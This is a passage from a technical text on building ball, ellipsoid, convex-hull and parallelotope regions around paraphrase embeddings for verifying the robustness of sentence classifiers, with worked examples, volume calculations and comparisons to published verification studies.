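In 30 dimensions, a program stores 31 numbers for a ball and 60 for a box. To test a new embedding, it adds up the squared differences from the centre and stops once the total exceeds $r^2$. A ball also needs no singular value decomposition, because rotating the data moves the ball's centre but doesn't change its radius.

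### Balls and cubes with the same name

The "epsilon-ball" in many papers is really an epsilon-cube, because it is defined with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest coordinate difference. Casadio and colleagues note that this norm is a common choice in practice. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length and gives a round ball, while the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute differences and gives a diamond.

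The same $\epsilon$ therefore describes regions of very different sizes. A round ball of radius $\epsilon$ fits inside the cube of half-width $\epsilon$ and touches the middle of every face. In $m$ dimensions, the cube's corners are $\epsilon\sqrt{m}$ from the centre, or 5.5 times the ball's radius when $m = 30$ and 19.6 times when $m = 384$. A proof over the cube also covers the ball, but not the other way round, because the ball excludes the corners.

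### Centring the ball on the original sentence

The simplest construction puts the centre at the original sentence's embedding $\hat{x}$ and sets the radius to the distance of the farthest perturbation:

$$r=\max_i \|x^{(i)}-\hat{x}\|_2 .$$

Building the hypersphere takes one pass over the $q$ points, as building a box does. In the earlier four-point example, the original is at $(0,0)$ and the perturbations are at $(1,1)$, $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$. The two farthest perturbations are 5 from the original, so the ball has radius 5 and area 78.5. If $(1,1)$ were the original, the radius would be 3.606 and the area 40.8. The ball is largest when rewording moves the embedding mostly in one direction, because half of the ball then extends in the opposite direction, where there are no paraphrases.

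This ball is useful because new paraphrases are likely to fall inside it. Suppose five rewordings set the radius and a sixth comes from the same source. The sixth falls outside only if it is the farthest of the six from the original, which has a probability of $1/6$, so it falls inside with probability $5/6$ in any number of dimensions. For a box, the probability of falling inside can shrink quickly as dimensions are added. The $5/6$ is an average over sentences, and it does not apply to users who phrase things differently from the paraphrase generator.

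### The smallest enclosing ball

The second construction drops the requirement that the original be at the centre and looks for the centre that minimises the largest distance:

$$c^{*}=\arg\min_c \max_i \|x^{(i)}-c\|_2 .$$

In the example, the centre lies on the diagonal at $(t,t)$ by symmetry. Setting its distance to $(0,0)$ equal to its distance to $(4,3)$ gives $2t^2=25-14t+2t^2$, so $t=25/14\approx1.786$.

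| Centre | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence, $(0,0)$ | 5 | 78.5 |
| The point $(1,1)$ | 3.606 | 40.8 |
| Mean of the four points, $(2,2)$ | 2.828 | 25.1 |
| Smallest enclosing ball, $(1.786,\,1.786)$ | 2.525 | 20.0 |

Even the smallest ball is larger than the ordinary box, which has area 16, and the rotated box, which has area 7. It excludes the ordinary box's empty corners $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ but still contains $(3.5,0.5)$, the negative sentence that rotating the box removed.

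The ball centred on the original has at most twice the radius of the smallest ball, because the original lies inside the smallest ball and no two points in a ball are farther apart than its diameter. The example nearly reaches this limit, with a ratio of 1.98.

Emo Welzl's 1991 algorithm exactly finds the smallest ball that contains all the points. It adds the points one at a time in random order. If the next point already lies in the current ball, nothing changes. Otherwise, that point must lie on the surface of the new ball, and the algorithm solves the problem again for the earlier points with this extra condition. In a fixed dimension, the expected running time is proportional to the number of points, but it grows factorially with the dimension.

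That growth matters less for paraphrases, because seven points span at most six dimensions, even if each has 30 coordinates. For each of the 127 non-empty subsets of the seven points, a program could find the smallest ball that has the subset on its surface, then keep the smallest of these balls that contains all seven points. Seventeen points have 131,071 non-empty subsets, so Welzl's method or an approximation is a better choice for them.

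A common approximation for many dimensions is the 2003 method of Mihai Bădoiu and Kenneth Clarkson. It starts with the centre $c_1$ at any of the points. At step $i$, it finds the point $p$ farthest from the current centre and moves part of the way towards it:

$$c_{i+1}=c_i+\frac{p-c_i}{i+1}.$$

The centre starts at $(0,0)$ and moves halfway to $(4,3)$, reaching $(2,1.5)$. It then moves a third of the way to $(3,4)$, reaching $(2.33,2.33)$, and a quarter of the way back to $(0,0)$, reaching $(1.75,1.75)$. The farthest point is now 2.574 away, 2% more than the smallest possible radius.

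To guarantee a radius within a fraction $\delta$ of the smallest possible, the method needs about $1/\delta^2$ steps, each of which reads all $qm$ numbers. For 17 points in 30 dimensions and 1% accuracy, this takes about 5 million coordinate differences per sentence, or 17 billion for 3,400 sentences, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Stopping early is safe if the radius is set to the largest distance from the final centre, because the ball then still contains every point.

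The smallest ball around a set of paraphrases is easier to verify than a larger ball that contains it, but it can miss new paraphrases because it is fitted to the samples rather than to the distribution they came from. Suppose rewordings scatter around the original in 30 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Five of them typically lie about 5.5 from the original and 7.7 from each other, so the smallest ball around them has a radius of about 4.9. A sixth is typically about 6.0 from that ball's centre, so it usually falls outside. The smallest ball centred on the original that contains all five has a radius of about 6.2 and contains the sixth five times out of six.

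### Turning a cosine threshold into a radius

A radius can also come from a similarity threshold, without any sampled paraphrases. For embeddings of length 1, expanding $\|u-v\|^2=\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-2\,u\cdot v$ gives the earlier formula $2-2\cos(u,v)$, so every cosine threshold corresponds to one Euclidean distance:

| Cosine | Angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.316 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.447 |
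| 0.8 | 37° | 0.632 |
| 0.6 | 53° | 0.894 |
| 0 | 90° | 1.414 |

The paraphrase filter's threshold of 0.6 would give a ball of radius 0.894, far larger than the distance of 0.05 between the nearest sentences in the 2022 experiments. A threshold can work for filtering rewordings of one sentence and still be far too loose to define a region, because the region also contains unrelated sentences.

The encoder also cannot produce most of the vectors in the ball. All embeddings have length 1, while the ball around one of them contains vectors with lengths from 0.106 to 1.894. If the head mislabels a vector of length 0.5, the proof fails even though no sentence could produce that vector.

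The conversion fails after principal component analysis. Subtracting the mean preserves distances but changes lengths, so the vectors no longer have length 1. Discarding coordinates then shrinks distances by an amount that varies from pair to pair. For example, $u=(0.6,0,0.8)$ and $v=(0.6,0,-0.8)$ have a cosine of $-0.28$ and are 1.6 apart, but they become the same point when the third coordinate is discarded.

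The reduction never moves points apart, so every sentence with a cosine above 0.6 still lies within 0.894 of the original. But sentences with a much lower cosine may now lie there too. It is better to apply the cosine filter to the full embeddings and then measure the radius on the reduced ones.

### Ellipsoids

A ball extends equally in every direction, even if the paraphrases vary in only a few. In the example, the smallest ball extends 2.5 on each side of the diagonal, although the points extend only 0.71. An ellipsoid is a ball stretched by a matrix $L$:

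$$\{c+Lu : \|u\|_2\le 1\}.$$

The smallest ellipse around the four points is centred at $(2.33,2.33)$, with semi-axes of 3.30 along the diagonal and 0.82 across it. The ellipse has an area of 8.46, less than half the ball's, and excludes the negative sentence at $(3.5,0.5)$.

Fitting an ellipsoid to one sentence's points has the same problem as rotating each sentence's box separately. In 30 dimensions, the smallest ellipsoid around fewer than 31 points is flat. An ellipsoid in 30 dimensions also takes 495 numbers to store.

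One remedy is to use the same $L$ for every sentence and estimate it from the differences between originals and paraphrases across the whole data set. The ellipsoids' long axes then follow the directions in which rewording moves embeddings, whereas the shared rotation for boxes follows the directions in which the sentences themselves differ. Multiplying the embeddings by $L^{-1}$ turns all the ellipsoids into balls. The head's first layer can compensate for this change, as it does for a rotation, by using weights $ML$ instead of $M$.

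Casadio and colleagues mention round regions but test no balls or ellipsoids, because boxes take less computation. Building a ball centred on the original takes about as long as building a box, so construction can't be the main obstacle for such a ball. Verification is harder to adapt, because Marabou, their complete verifier, extends a method for linear constraints, and a ball is a quadratic constraint. They also warn that propagating ellipsoids through nonlinear layers can take a lot of computation.

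### Language models verified over Euclidean balls

Earlier researchers verified language models over Euclidean balls around the embeddings of single words. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, trained small transformers to classify reviews as positive or negative. They let one or two words of a review vary within a ball, with the others fixed, and computed the largest radius for which they could prove the label stays the same. They repeated the one-word experiment with cubes and diamonds. The table gives their averages for one varying word on the Yelp reviews. The "nearest harmful word" is the closest word in the vocabulary that changes the label when it replaces the original.

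| Layers | Proved ball radius | Nearest harmful word ($\ell_2$) | Proved cube half-width | Nearest harmful word ($\ell_\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.043 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.013 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.006 | 0.187 |

With one layer, the proved ball reaches 48% of the way to the nearest harmful word, while the cube reaches 27%. With three layers, the figures drop to 7% and 3%. The distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changes, so the drop probably comes mostly from looser bounds. If the word embeddings have 256 coordinates, like the model's hidden layers, the one-layer ball has about $10^{40}$ times the volume of the one-layer cube. This comparison uses the same verifier and model for both shapes and favours the ball, but the larger region does not necessarily contain more synonyms.

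The advantage depends on the verifier. Shi and colleagues also ran interval bound propagation, which tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. On the one-layer Yelp model, it proved the same average radius of 0.00031 for all three shapes. One would expect this if the method replaces each region with the cube around it.

Later methods verified larger balls. In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) extended zonotopes to handle round regions. An ordinary zonotope adds up line segments whose coefficients each vary independently between $-1$ and 1, so it has flat faces. Their version can also limit the joint Euclidean length of a group of coefficients, which lets it represent a ball exactly. They report average radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. In *GaLileo*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) reported radii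 up to 3.24 times those of Shi's method in similar running times, and let three or more words vary at once.

Recent work still mostly defines regions around words or tokens (pieces of words). *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a separate region of radius $\epsilon$ for each varying word. In tests of ten models on 1,400 tasks, its method was more precise than Shi's on most of them, but slower.

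*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies a single attention head, the part of a transformer that weighs how much one token should draw on others, and lets each token vary in a ball, an ellipsoid or a box. The head multiplies two varying vectors, and Ataei proves that finding its exact worst case over boxes is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to exist. If the token whose attention is being computed stays fixed, the problem can be solved efficiently for both boxes and ellipsoids. The small classifier heads used with paraphrase regions contain no attention, so these results would matter only if researchers verified the encoder too.

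For word-level balls, Shi and colleagues search for the largest radius they can verify, whereas the rewordings determine a paraphrase ball's radius, and the verifier must accept or reject that radius. A full rewording can change every word, so it does not fit in a region that lets only one or two words vary.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study balls around the embeddings of whole sentences. They use a reference encoder, whose outputs have length 1, and a target encoder, which feeds the classifier. A text counts as a paraphrase if its reference embedding lies in the ball of radius $\eta$ around the original's. They ask how far a paraphrase's target embedding can be from the original's.

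To answer this, they approximate small rewordings by a continuous vector $u$. The squared movement is then approximately $u^{\top}Bu$ in the reference encoder and $u^{\top}Au$ in the target encoder. The largest possible movement in the target encoder is

$$\eta\sqrt{\lambda^{*}},\qquad \lambda^{*}=\max_{u\neq0}\frac{u^{\top}Au}{u^{\top}Bu}.$$

For example, suppose one kind of rewording moves the reference embedding by 1 and the target embedding by 2. Another, at right angles to the first in both encoders, moves them by 0.5 and 3. The ratios of squared movements are 4 and 36, so $\lambda^{*}=36$. A reference ball of radius 0.1 then becomes an ellipse in the target space with half-axes of 0.2 and 0.6. A ball containing this ellipse would need a radius of 0.6, which is three times what is needed in the first direction.

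If a rewording moves the target embedding but not the reference embedding, $\lambda^{*}$ is unbounded, so a small reference ball does not limit how far the target embedding can move. The formula also ignores higher-order terms, so it describes small rewordings but does not prove anything that holds for every vector in a ball of a given size.

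## Building a convex hull, exactly or approximately

The convex hull of $q$ embeddings is the set of all their weighted averages:

$$C=\{w_1x^{(1)}+\dots+w_qx^{(q)} : w_i\ge 0 \text{ for every } i,\ \ w_1+\dots+w_q=1\}.$$

A weight of 1 on one sentence gives that sentence's embedding, and equal weights give the mean. In the four-point example, the hull is the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$. Its area is $\tfrac12|4\cdot4-3\cdot3|=3.5$, half that of the rotated box and less than a quarter of the ordinary box. The fourth point, $(1,1)$, lies inside the triangle, with weights of $5/7$, $1/7$ and $1/7$ on the corners, so the hull would be the same without it. The negative sentence at $(3.5,0.5)$ lies outside the hull.

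Any convex region that contains the points also contains their hull. Boxes, balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes are all convex, so if the head mislabels any vector in the hull, no proof can succeed over any of these shapes around the same points. The fraction of hulls in which the head labels every vector correctly is therefore an upper limit on the fraction that can be verified with any other convex shape.

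### The cost of listing the faces

Casadio and colleagues left hulls out of ANTONIO because they take too much computation. In their 2025 paper, they write that building a hull from $p$ points in $m$ dimensions takes on the order of $p^{m/2}$ steps. In 30 dimensions, that is $7^{15}$, or almost 5 trillion, for seven points and about $3\times10^{18}$ for 17 points.

This formula describes how the worst-case computation needed to list the hull's facets, the flat pieces of its boundary, grows as points are added in a fixed number of dimensions. It is misleading when there are fewer points than dimensions. Seven points that span six dimensions, the most they can, form a simplex, the six-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. A simplex has one facet opposite each corner, so this hull has seven. In 30 dimensions, 24 equations and seven inequalities describe it completely, and a computer can find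 them almost instantly.

The formula is more realistic for large sets. For all 3,400 positive robot questions in 30 dimensions, it gives about $10^{53}$ steps, so listing the facets of a hull around the whole class could well be impossible.

Casadio and colleagues also reject faster methods that build a smaller region inside the hull, because such regions contain almost no sentence embeddings. But a new paraphrase almost never lies in the exact hull around one sentence either, because that hull is flat, like a box rotated for that sentence alone. This flatness is a better reason to avoid the hull than the computation needed to build it.

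### Replacing coordinates with weights

A verifier can work with a hull without knowing its facets. With the embeddings in the rows of the matrix $X$, as before, every point in the hull is $x=X^{\top}w$ for some list of weights $w$. The head's first layer then computes

$$Mx+b=(MX^{\top})w+b .$$

This is the same method as for the rotated box, except that the new first layer takes the weights $w_i$ as inputs instead of rotated coordinates. Column $i$ of $MX^{\top}$ is what the old layer computes for sentence $i$ before adding $b$. For example, a unit with weights $(2,1)$ gives 0, 3, 11 and 10 for the four example points, so over the hull it computes $0w_1+3w_2+11w_3+10w_4$ before adding its bias.

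The weights sum to 1, so one of them is redundant. If the original sentence is $x^{(1)}$, substituting $w_1=1-w_2-\dots-w_q$ gives

$$x=x^{(1)}+\sum_{i=2}^{q}w_i\,(x^{(i)}-x^{(1)}),\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad \sum_{i=2}^{q}w_i\le1 .$$

For a sentence and its six word-level versions, the verifier now has six inputs instead of 30. This could help verifiers that divide the input region into pieces, because halving the range of every input gives 64 pieces with six inputs and more than a billion with 30.

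The idea predates the claim that hulls are infeasible. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) bounds each first-layer unit over a hull by passing the hull's vertices through the layer, with "no need to compute the convex hull polytope".

### Giving the sum constraint to a verifier

The verifier also has to enforce the limit on the sum of the weights, which is easy in Marabou because it is one more linear constraint. Casadio and colleagues already use Marabou for their boxes, so they could have used it to verify hulls too.

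Other verifiers may accept only a lower and an upper limit for each input, which is how competition queries normally describe the input region. The constraint can then apply to the output instead. The baseline head needs one extra hidden unit that computes $w_2+\dots+w_q$ and a third output that copies the result. The sum is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The verifier lets each weight range from 0 to 1 and searches for a counterexample in which the wrong class scores at least as high as the right one and the third output is at most 1. Any such counterexample lies in the hull, and if a complete verifier finds none, the head labels the whole hull correctly.

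This helps less with an incomplete verifier that bounds each output separately. Such a verifier cannot combine the two conditions, so it has to prove a positive margin for all weights between 0 and 1, including weights that sum to more than 1.

Some verifiers can make better use of the extra condition. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes an addition to α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 verification competition, which splits hard problems into subproblems. The addition uses linear constraints, including those on the output, to tighten the bounds for each subproblem. In some cases it reduced the number of subproblems by 96%. A limit on the sum of the weights is also a linear constraint, but the reduction for hulls could be very different.

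### Testing whether a sentence lies in the hull

A new embedding $x$ lies in the hull exactly when there are non-negative weights $w$ that sum to 1 and satisfy $X^{\top}w=x$. Finding them is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly at this size. With seven points in general position, at most one set of weights satisfies the equations, so the computer can simply solve them and check that no weight is negative.

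Measuring coverage on the robot data means testing 491 million pairs of sentences and regions, but not every pair requires solving a linear program. The hull lies inside the box around the same points, so any embedding outside the box is also outside the hull.

Since the hull around one sentence is flat, it is more informative to measure how far a new embedding is from it:

$$d(x)=\min_{w}\|x-X^{\top}w\|_2 .$$

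Chok and Vasil (2023), in *Optimization Over a Probability Simplex*, propose an iterative method for convex problems over nonnegative weights that sum to one. Finding the point in a convex hull nearest to a given point is one such problem.

The same idea gives the hull some volume. A padded hull includes a small cube of half-width $\eta$ around each point of the original hull, so it contains every vector of the form $X^{\top}w+e$, where each coordinate of $e$ lies between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. The verifier needs 30 more bounded inputs for $e$, and the first layer computes $MX^{\top}w+Me+b$. Choosing $\eta$ raises the same difficulty as choosing $\epsilon$ for a cube. One option is to set some paraphrases aside, measure how far they lie from the hulls, and choose an $\eta$ that covers most of them.

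### Word-level simplices

Huang and colleagues represent a text by joining its word or character vectors into one long vector. The corners of the hull are the original text and every version with one permitted substitution. A box around the same points would be far too loose, because it would also contain versions in which every word changes at once.

To allow up to $\delta$ substitutions, they stretch the hull away from the original by a factor of $\delta$. Suppose two substitutions in different places change the original vector $x_0$ by $d_1$ and $d_2$. The text with both substitutions is at $x_0+d_1+d_2$, which is halfway between $x_0+2d_1$ and $x_0+2d_2$, two corners of the stretched hull. In their film-review data, a sentence can have up to 206 variants with one typo and more than 1.4 million with three. Stretching the hull of the one-typo variants by a factor of three covers the larger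 set without adding corners.

This shortcut does not work for sentence encoders. An encoder processes the whole sentence at once, so the effect of two changes is generally not the sum of their separate effects. A hull around sampled paraphrases is therefore not guaranteed to contain the embedding of a sentence that combines their changes.

Huang and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on film reviews. They could also check every permitted combination of up to three typos one by one, which is impossible for paraphrases. After ordinary training, the network labelled 79.8% of the unaltered test sentences correctly, but only 10.3% kept the right label under every combination. Training on the hull's bounds raised the share that stayed correct under every combination to 73.1%, while accuracy on unaltered sentences fell to 74.2%. With this training, the hull proofs succeeded about as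 often as the exhaustive check, even though a hull also contains averages that correspond to no text. Without it, the bounds were usually too loose to prove anything.

The researchers suspected that the hulls were too large because synonyms can have very different vectors. They repeated the word-level experiments with vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together, and the number of examples they could verify rose by up to 33.2%.

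Another source of looseness is that their method uses the hull only in the first layer and then replaces it with a box around that layer's outputs. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs*, use more of the simplex's structure. Suppose that a ReLU unit receives $-2$, 1 and 3 at the corners of a triangle, so that it outputs 0, 1 and 3. A ReLU is convex, so its output at any point of the triangle cannot exceed the weighted average of its outputs at the corners. At the triangle's centre, this gives an upper limit of 1.33. The usual method, which considers only the range from $-2$ to 3, gives 1.6. (The true output there is 0.67.)

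For one unit, the corner rule gives the tightest upper limit possible in a convex description, and the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of corners. The equivalent description for a box can need exponentially many constraints. Singh and colleagues rescale the outputs of each hidden layer so that they also lie in a simplex, which lets them apply the rule throughout the network. One pass of their method takes about twice as much computation as one pass of CROWN, a standard bound-propagation method.

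On image classifiers whose permitted changes form a simplex, this added up to 14.4 percentage points to the share of images that were both correctly classified and verified, with the same computing budget as earlier methods. Singh and colleagues also verified a classifier that identifies a dish from a photograph and a recipe, allowing the recipe to change to any text. They represent a text by the average of its word vectors, so every possible recipe lies in the convex hull of the vocabulary's word vectors. Their method verified up to 25% more than the best earlier one in the same time.

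The paraphrase problem has the same mathematical form, a linear layer applied to weights in a simplex, and has far fewer corners. Singh's method should therefore apply to paraphrase hulls with little change, although the gain may be smaller because the baseline head has only one hidden layer.

### Shapes between the hull and the box

Dropping the limit on the sum, so that each of $w_2,\dots,w_q$ can take any value from 0 to 1, gives a simpler region called a parallelotope, which generalizes a parallelogram to any number of dimensions. In the four-point example, after removing the redundant point $(1,1)$, the parallelotope has corners at $(0,0)$, $(4,3)$, $(3,4)$ and $(7,7)$ and an area of 7. If $(1,1)$ stays in the list, the region becomes a hexagon of area 9 that reaches $(8,8)$, so removing redundant points first is worthwhile.

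A parallelotope is a zonotope whose line segments run from the original sentence to each of its perturbations. Casadio and colleagues see zonotopes as a promising compromise between hulls and boxes. The weight encoding makes zonotopes usable even in verifiers that accept only boxes, because any zonotope $c+\lambda_1g_1+\dots+\lambda_pg_p$, with each $\lambda_i$ between $-1$ and 1, is the output of a linear layer applied to a box of $\lambda$ values.

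They also give the complexity of building a zonotope from $p$ segments as $O(m\cdot p)$. This excludes the work of choosing the segments, whereas the complexity they give for a hull covers all the work starting from the points. The parallelotope comes with its own segments, but it can be much larger than necessary.

If the weights on $b$ perturbations in general position vary independently from 0 to 1, the resulting region has $b!$ times the volume of the convex hull, measured within their span. Counting the original as a point, the factor is 2 for a triangle, 720 for seven points and about $2\times10^{13}$ for 17. The extra volume lies where several weights are large together, as if the changes could be added up. If six perturbations all shift the embedding by the same amount in the same direction, the corner that applies every change in full is six times as far from the original as any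 of them. If the shifts are perpendicular to each other, it is about 2.4 times as far.

A better-chosen parallelotope encloses less extra volume. In three dimensions, the construction above surrounds a tetrahedron with six times its volume. The best choice reduces that factor to three, because four alternate corners of a cube form a regular tetrahedron with a third of the cube's volume. In general, the best factor is $b!$ divided by the largest determinant of a $b\times b$ matrix of zeros and ones. For seven points, $b=6$ and that determinant is 9, so the factor falls from 720 to 80. The verifier still receives six inputs with fixed limits.

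Another approach starts with a box and cuts parts away. In the example, the overlap of the ordinary box and the rotated box has an area of 6.5. Adding limits in more directions brings the region closer to the hull, and each added limit can become an extra output, like the limit on the sum.

| Region | Area in the four-point example | Verifier inputs for seven sentences in 30 coordinates | Limits |
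|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 3.5 | 6 weights | each from 0 to 1, with a sum of at most 1 |
| Overlap of the two boxes | 6.5 | 30 coordinates | two per coordinate in both sets of axes |
| Parallelotope from the original | 7 | 6 weights | each from 0 to 1 |
| Rotated box | 7 | 30 coordinates | two per coordinate |
| Ordinary box | 16 | 30 coordinates | two per coordinate |

A region with a larger area does not always contain the smaller ones. The parallelotope's corner at $(7,7)$ lies outside both boxes, so a proof over either box does not cover that corner. The parallelotope around one sentence is as flat as the hull and needs the same padding to contain new paraphrases. Casadio and colleagues compared zonotopes with boxes using CORA, a verifier that supports both.

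### Do averages of paraphrases resemble paraphrases?

Verifying a classifier on a hull makes most sense if the average of two paraphrases' embeddings resembles the embedding of a third paraphrase. Otherwise, a proof may fail because of vectors that no sentence produces.

One reason to doubt the resemblance is that the hull, like the ball built from a cosine threshold, contains vectors too short to be Sentence-BERT embeddings. Those embeddings have length 1, and an average of different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1. If seven embeddings all have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, their mean has length 0.81. The problem is much milder than for the ball, and it weakens further after the reduction to 30 coordinates, because a short reduced vector may come from a full embedding whose remaining length lies in the discarded coordinates.

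Bedratyuk (2026), in *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space*, embedded sentences made from three templates. Each template has four gaps, each with 18 possible words or phrases, for a total of 104,976 sentences per template. The variants are similar in meaning but not always strict paraphrases. Capturing 90% of the embeddings' spread takes 10 to 12 dimensions when one gap varies and 36 or 37 when all four do. A hull around seven points has only six dimensions, so it would miss some of the variation from changing even one phrase.

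Bedratyuk generated new vectors in two ways, by interpolating between existing embeddings and by slightly changing single embeddings. Bedratyuk then found the real sentence nearest to each new vector and checked how many of their five nearest neighbours the vector and the sentence shared. The overlap was 74% for interpolated vectors and 90% for slightly changed ones. Interpolated vectors also deviated more from the overall distribution of the real embeddings, with a score of 0.21 against 0.06.

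The comparison's design favours small disturbances, which start at a real embedding and stay close to it. A typo or a changed word also usually moves an embedding much less than interpolation does, since interpolation can join two sentences that differ in all four gaps. On a gently curved surface, halving the distance between two points brings their midpoint about four times closer to the surface, so averages of close paraphrases may be much more realistic than these figures suggest.

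It is also uncertain how strongly the embeddings curve. Bedratyuk found that curved surfaces fit them much better than flat ones, including on sentences left out of the fitting. But in 37 dimensions, the simplest curved model has 741 coefficients, compared with 38 for a flat one. Bedratyuk had also discarded the directions with the least spread, where a flat surface fits best. Template sentences may also behave differently from rewordings by a language model or a user.

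Researchers who train classifiers on convex hulls of synonyms treat averages of word vectors differently. In 2021, Yi Zhou and colleagues added random averages of each word's vector and its synonyms' vectors to the training data. That same year, Xinshuai Dong and colleagues penalised averages that mix many synonyms, to keep their simulated attacks close to real substitutions.

The weights can also help when a hull fails verification. If a counterexample has a weight of 0.95 on the original sentence and the rest on paraphrases that passed the cosine filter, it is within 0.045 of the original in the full embedding space, so it probably shows a weakness that a real sentence could trigger. A counterexample with seven equal weights is much harder to interpret. Researchers can look up the sentences with the largest weights, write rewordings that combine their features, and test whether the classifier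 mislabels any of them.

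## Comparing the regions by volume and by the new paraphrases they contain

In the four-point example, the areas ranged from 3.5 for the hull to 20 for the smallest ball. In 30 dimensions, ranking the regions by volume is a poor guide to how many new paraphrases each one contains.

### Computing the volumes

The volume of a box is the product of its widths. A ball's volume is its radius to the power $m$ times a constant that depends on the dimension:

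$$\mathrm{vol}(H)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}(b_j-a_j),\qquad \mathrm{vol}(B)=\frac{\pi^{m/2}}{\Gamma(m/2+1)}\,r^m .$$

For even $m$, $\Gamma(m/2+1)$ is the factorial of $m/2$, so the constant for 30 dimensions is $\pi^{15}/15!$, or about $2.2\times10^{-5}$.

In 30 dimensions, a cube of half-width 0.05 has sides of 0.1 and a volume of $10^{-30}$, while a cube of half-width 0.005 has a volume of $10^{-60}$. Making the cube ten times narrower therefore reduces its volume by a factor of $10^{30}$. The largest ball that fits inside a cube fills $2.0\times10^{-14}$ of its volume, and the ball that passes through the cube's corners has $2.9\times10^{8}$ times the cube's volume.

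Two regions of equal volume can contain very different vectors. For the cube of half-width 0.05, the ball of equal volume has a radius of 0.143. The ball extends beyond the middle of each face, which is 0.05 from the centre, but does not reach the corners, which are 0.274 away. Most of the volume of a ball or a cube also lies near the boundary, so shrinking either by 10% around its centre removes 96% of its volume, even if nearly all the paraphrases are in the part that remains.

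For a convex hull with $m+1$ corners, the volume is

$$\frac{1}{m!}\left|\det\left(x^{(2)}-x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(m+1)}-x^{(1)}\right)\right| .$$

The box around the origin and one point at distance 1 along each of the 30 axes has volume 1, while the convex hull of these 31 points has volume $1/30!$, or $3.8\times10^{-33}$. A hull of seven points has zero volume in 30 dimensions because it spans only six. Its six-dimensional volume is positive, but that cannot be compared with a 30-dimensional volume, just as an area cannot be compared with a length.

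### The measured volumes

Casadio and colleagues report the average volume of the boxes in each set and describe the volumes as comparable to that of the cube of half-width 0.05. The last column of the table gives the side length of a cube with the same volume, which is the 30th root of the volume.

| Region | Average volume | Equivalent side |
|---|---|---|
| Cube of half-width 0.005 | $1.00\times10^{-60}$ | 0.010 |
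| Cube of half-width 0.05 | $1.00\times10^{-30}$ | 0.100 |
| Robot, word-level boxes | $1.28\times10^{-30}$ | 0.101 |
| Robot, character-level boxes | $1.54\times10^{-30}$ | 0.101 |
| Robot, swapped characters only | $1.57\times10^{-31}$ | 0.094 |
| Medical, character-level boxes | $7.66\times10^{-31}$ | 0.099 |
| Medical, inserted characters only | $9.11\times10^{-33}$ | 0.086 |
| Medical, Polyjuice boxes | $2.01\times10^{-28}$ | 0.119 |

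The Polyjuice boxes have 22,000 times the average volume of the boxes for inserted characters, but their equivalent side is only 40% longer.

These averages are arithmetic means, so a few large boxes can determine them. The word-level robot boxes have a total volume of $3.7\times10^{-27}$. A single box with sides of about 0.13 has the same volume, so it could produce the published average even if every other box had no volume. In a milder case, if the equivalent sides follow a log-normal distribution with a spread of about 10%, the mean volume is 90 times the median, and the median word-level box has a side of 0.087 instead of 0.101. The cubes are all the same size, so a typical word-level box may well be smaller than the cube that appears to match it.

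The median log-volume would describe a typical box better, and dividing a log-volume by 30 gives the average log-width. Reporting the individual widths would also be useful, since one nearly constant coordinate can make the volume tiny while the other 29 stay wide. If any width is zero, the log-volume is undefined, so researchers also need to report how many dimensions have nonzero width.

Casadio and colleagues also divide the total volume of the boxes by the volume of one box around the whole training set. The result for the word-level robot boxes is $6.03\times10^{-23}$, which their table mislabels as a percentage. They find it encouraging that such a small part of the space contains almost half of the new sentences. The result is less surprising in terms of width. The box around the training set has an equivalent side of 0.72, so a word-level box is about a seventh as wide, and a seventh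 to the power 30 is about $4\times10^{-26}$. Nearly all of the large box is also empty, because sentences cluster in small parts of it.

The totals do not quite match the stated numbers of boxes. Dividing each total by its average gives 2,890 word-level robot boxes instead of 3,400, and 811 Polyjuice boxes instead of 989.

### The chance of containing a new paraphrase

If a ball is centred on the original sentence and just reaches the farthest of $b$ sampled paraphrases, it has a $b/(b+1)$ chance of containing a new paraphrase from the same source, as argued earlier. For six samples, the chance is 86%.

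The earlier calculation for a box around seven points extends to $n$ points and $m$ independent coordinates, where the probability that a new point lies inside is

$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^{m}.$$

This calculation treats the original sentence as one more random draw. If the original is always in the middle and only the six perturbations set the limits, the probability that a box around the seven points in 30 dimensions contains a new point falls from 0.018% to about 0.004%. In the opposite extreme from independence, where all the coordinates rise and fall together, a point inside the limits in one coordinate is inside them in all the others.

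| Points, including the original | Box, 30 independent coordinates | Box, 10 independent coordinates | Box, perfectly correlated coordinates | Ball centred on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.018% | 5.6% | 75% | 86% |
| 17 | 2.9% | 31% | 89% | 94% |
| 87 | 50% | 79% | 98% | 99% |

The ball needs far more volume to do this. Suppose seven perturbations scatter normally and independently around the original, with the same spread in all 30 coordinates, and the boxes around them have an average volume of $10^{-30}$. The ball around the original then typically has a radius of about 0.24 and a few million times the volume of the box.

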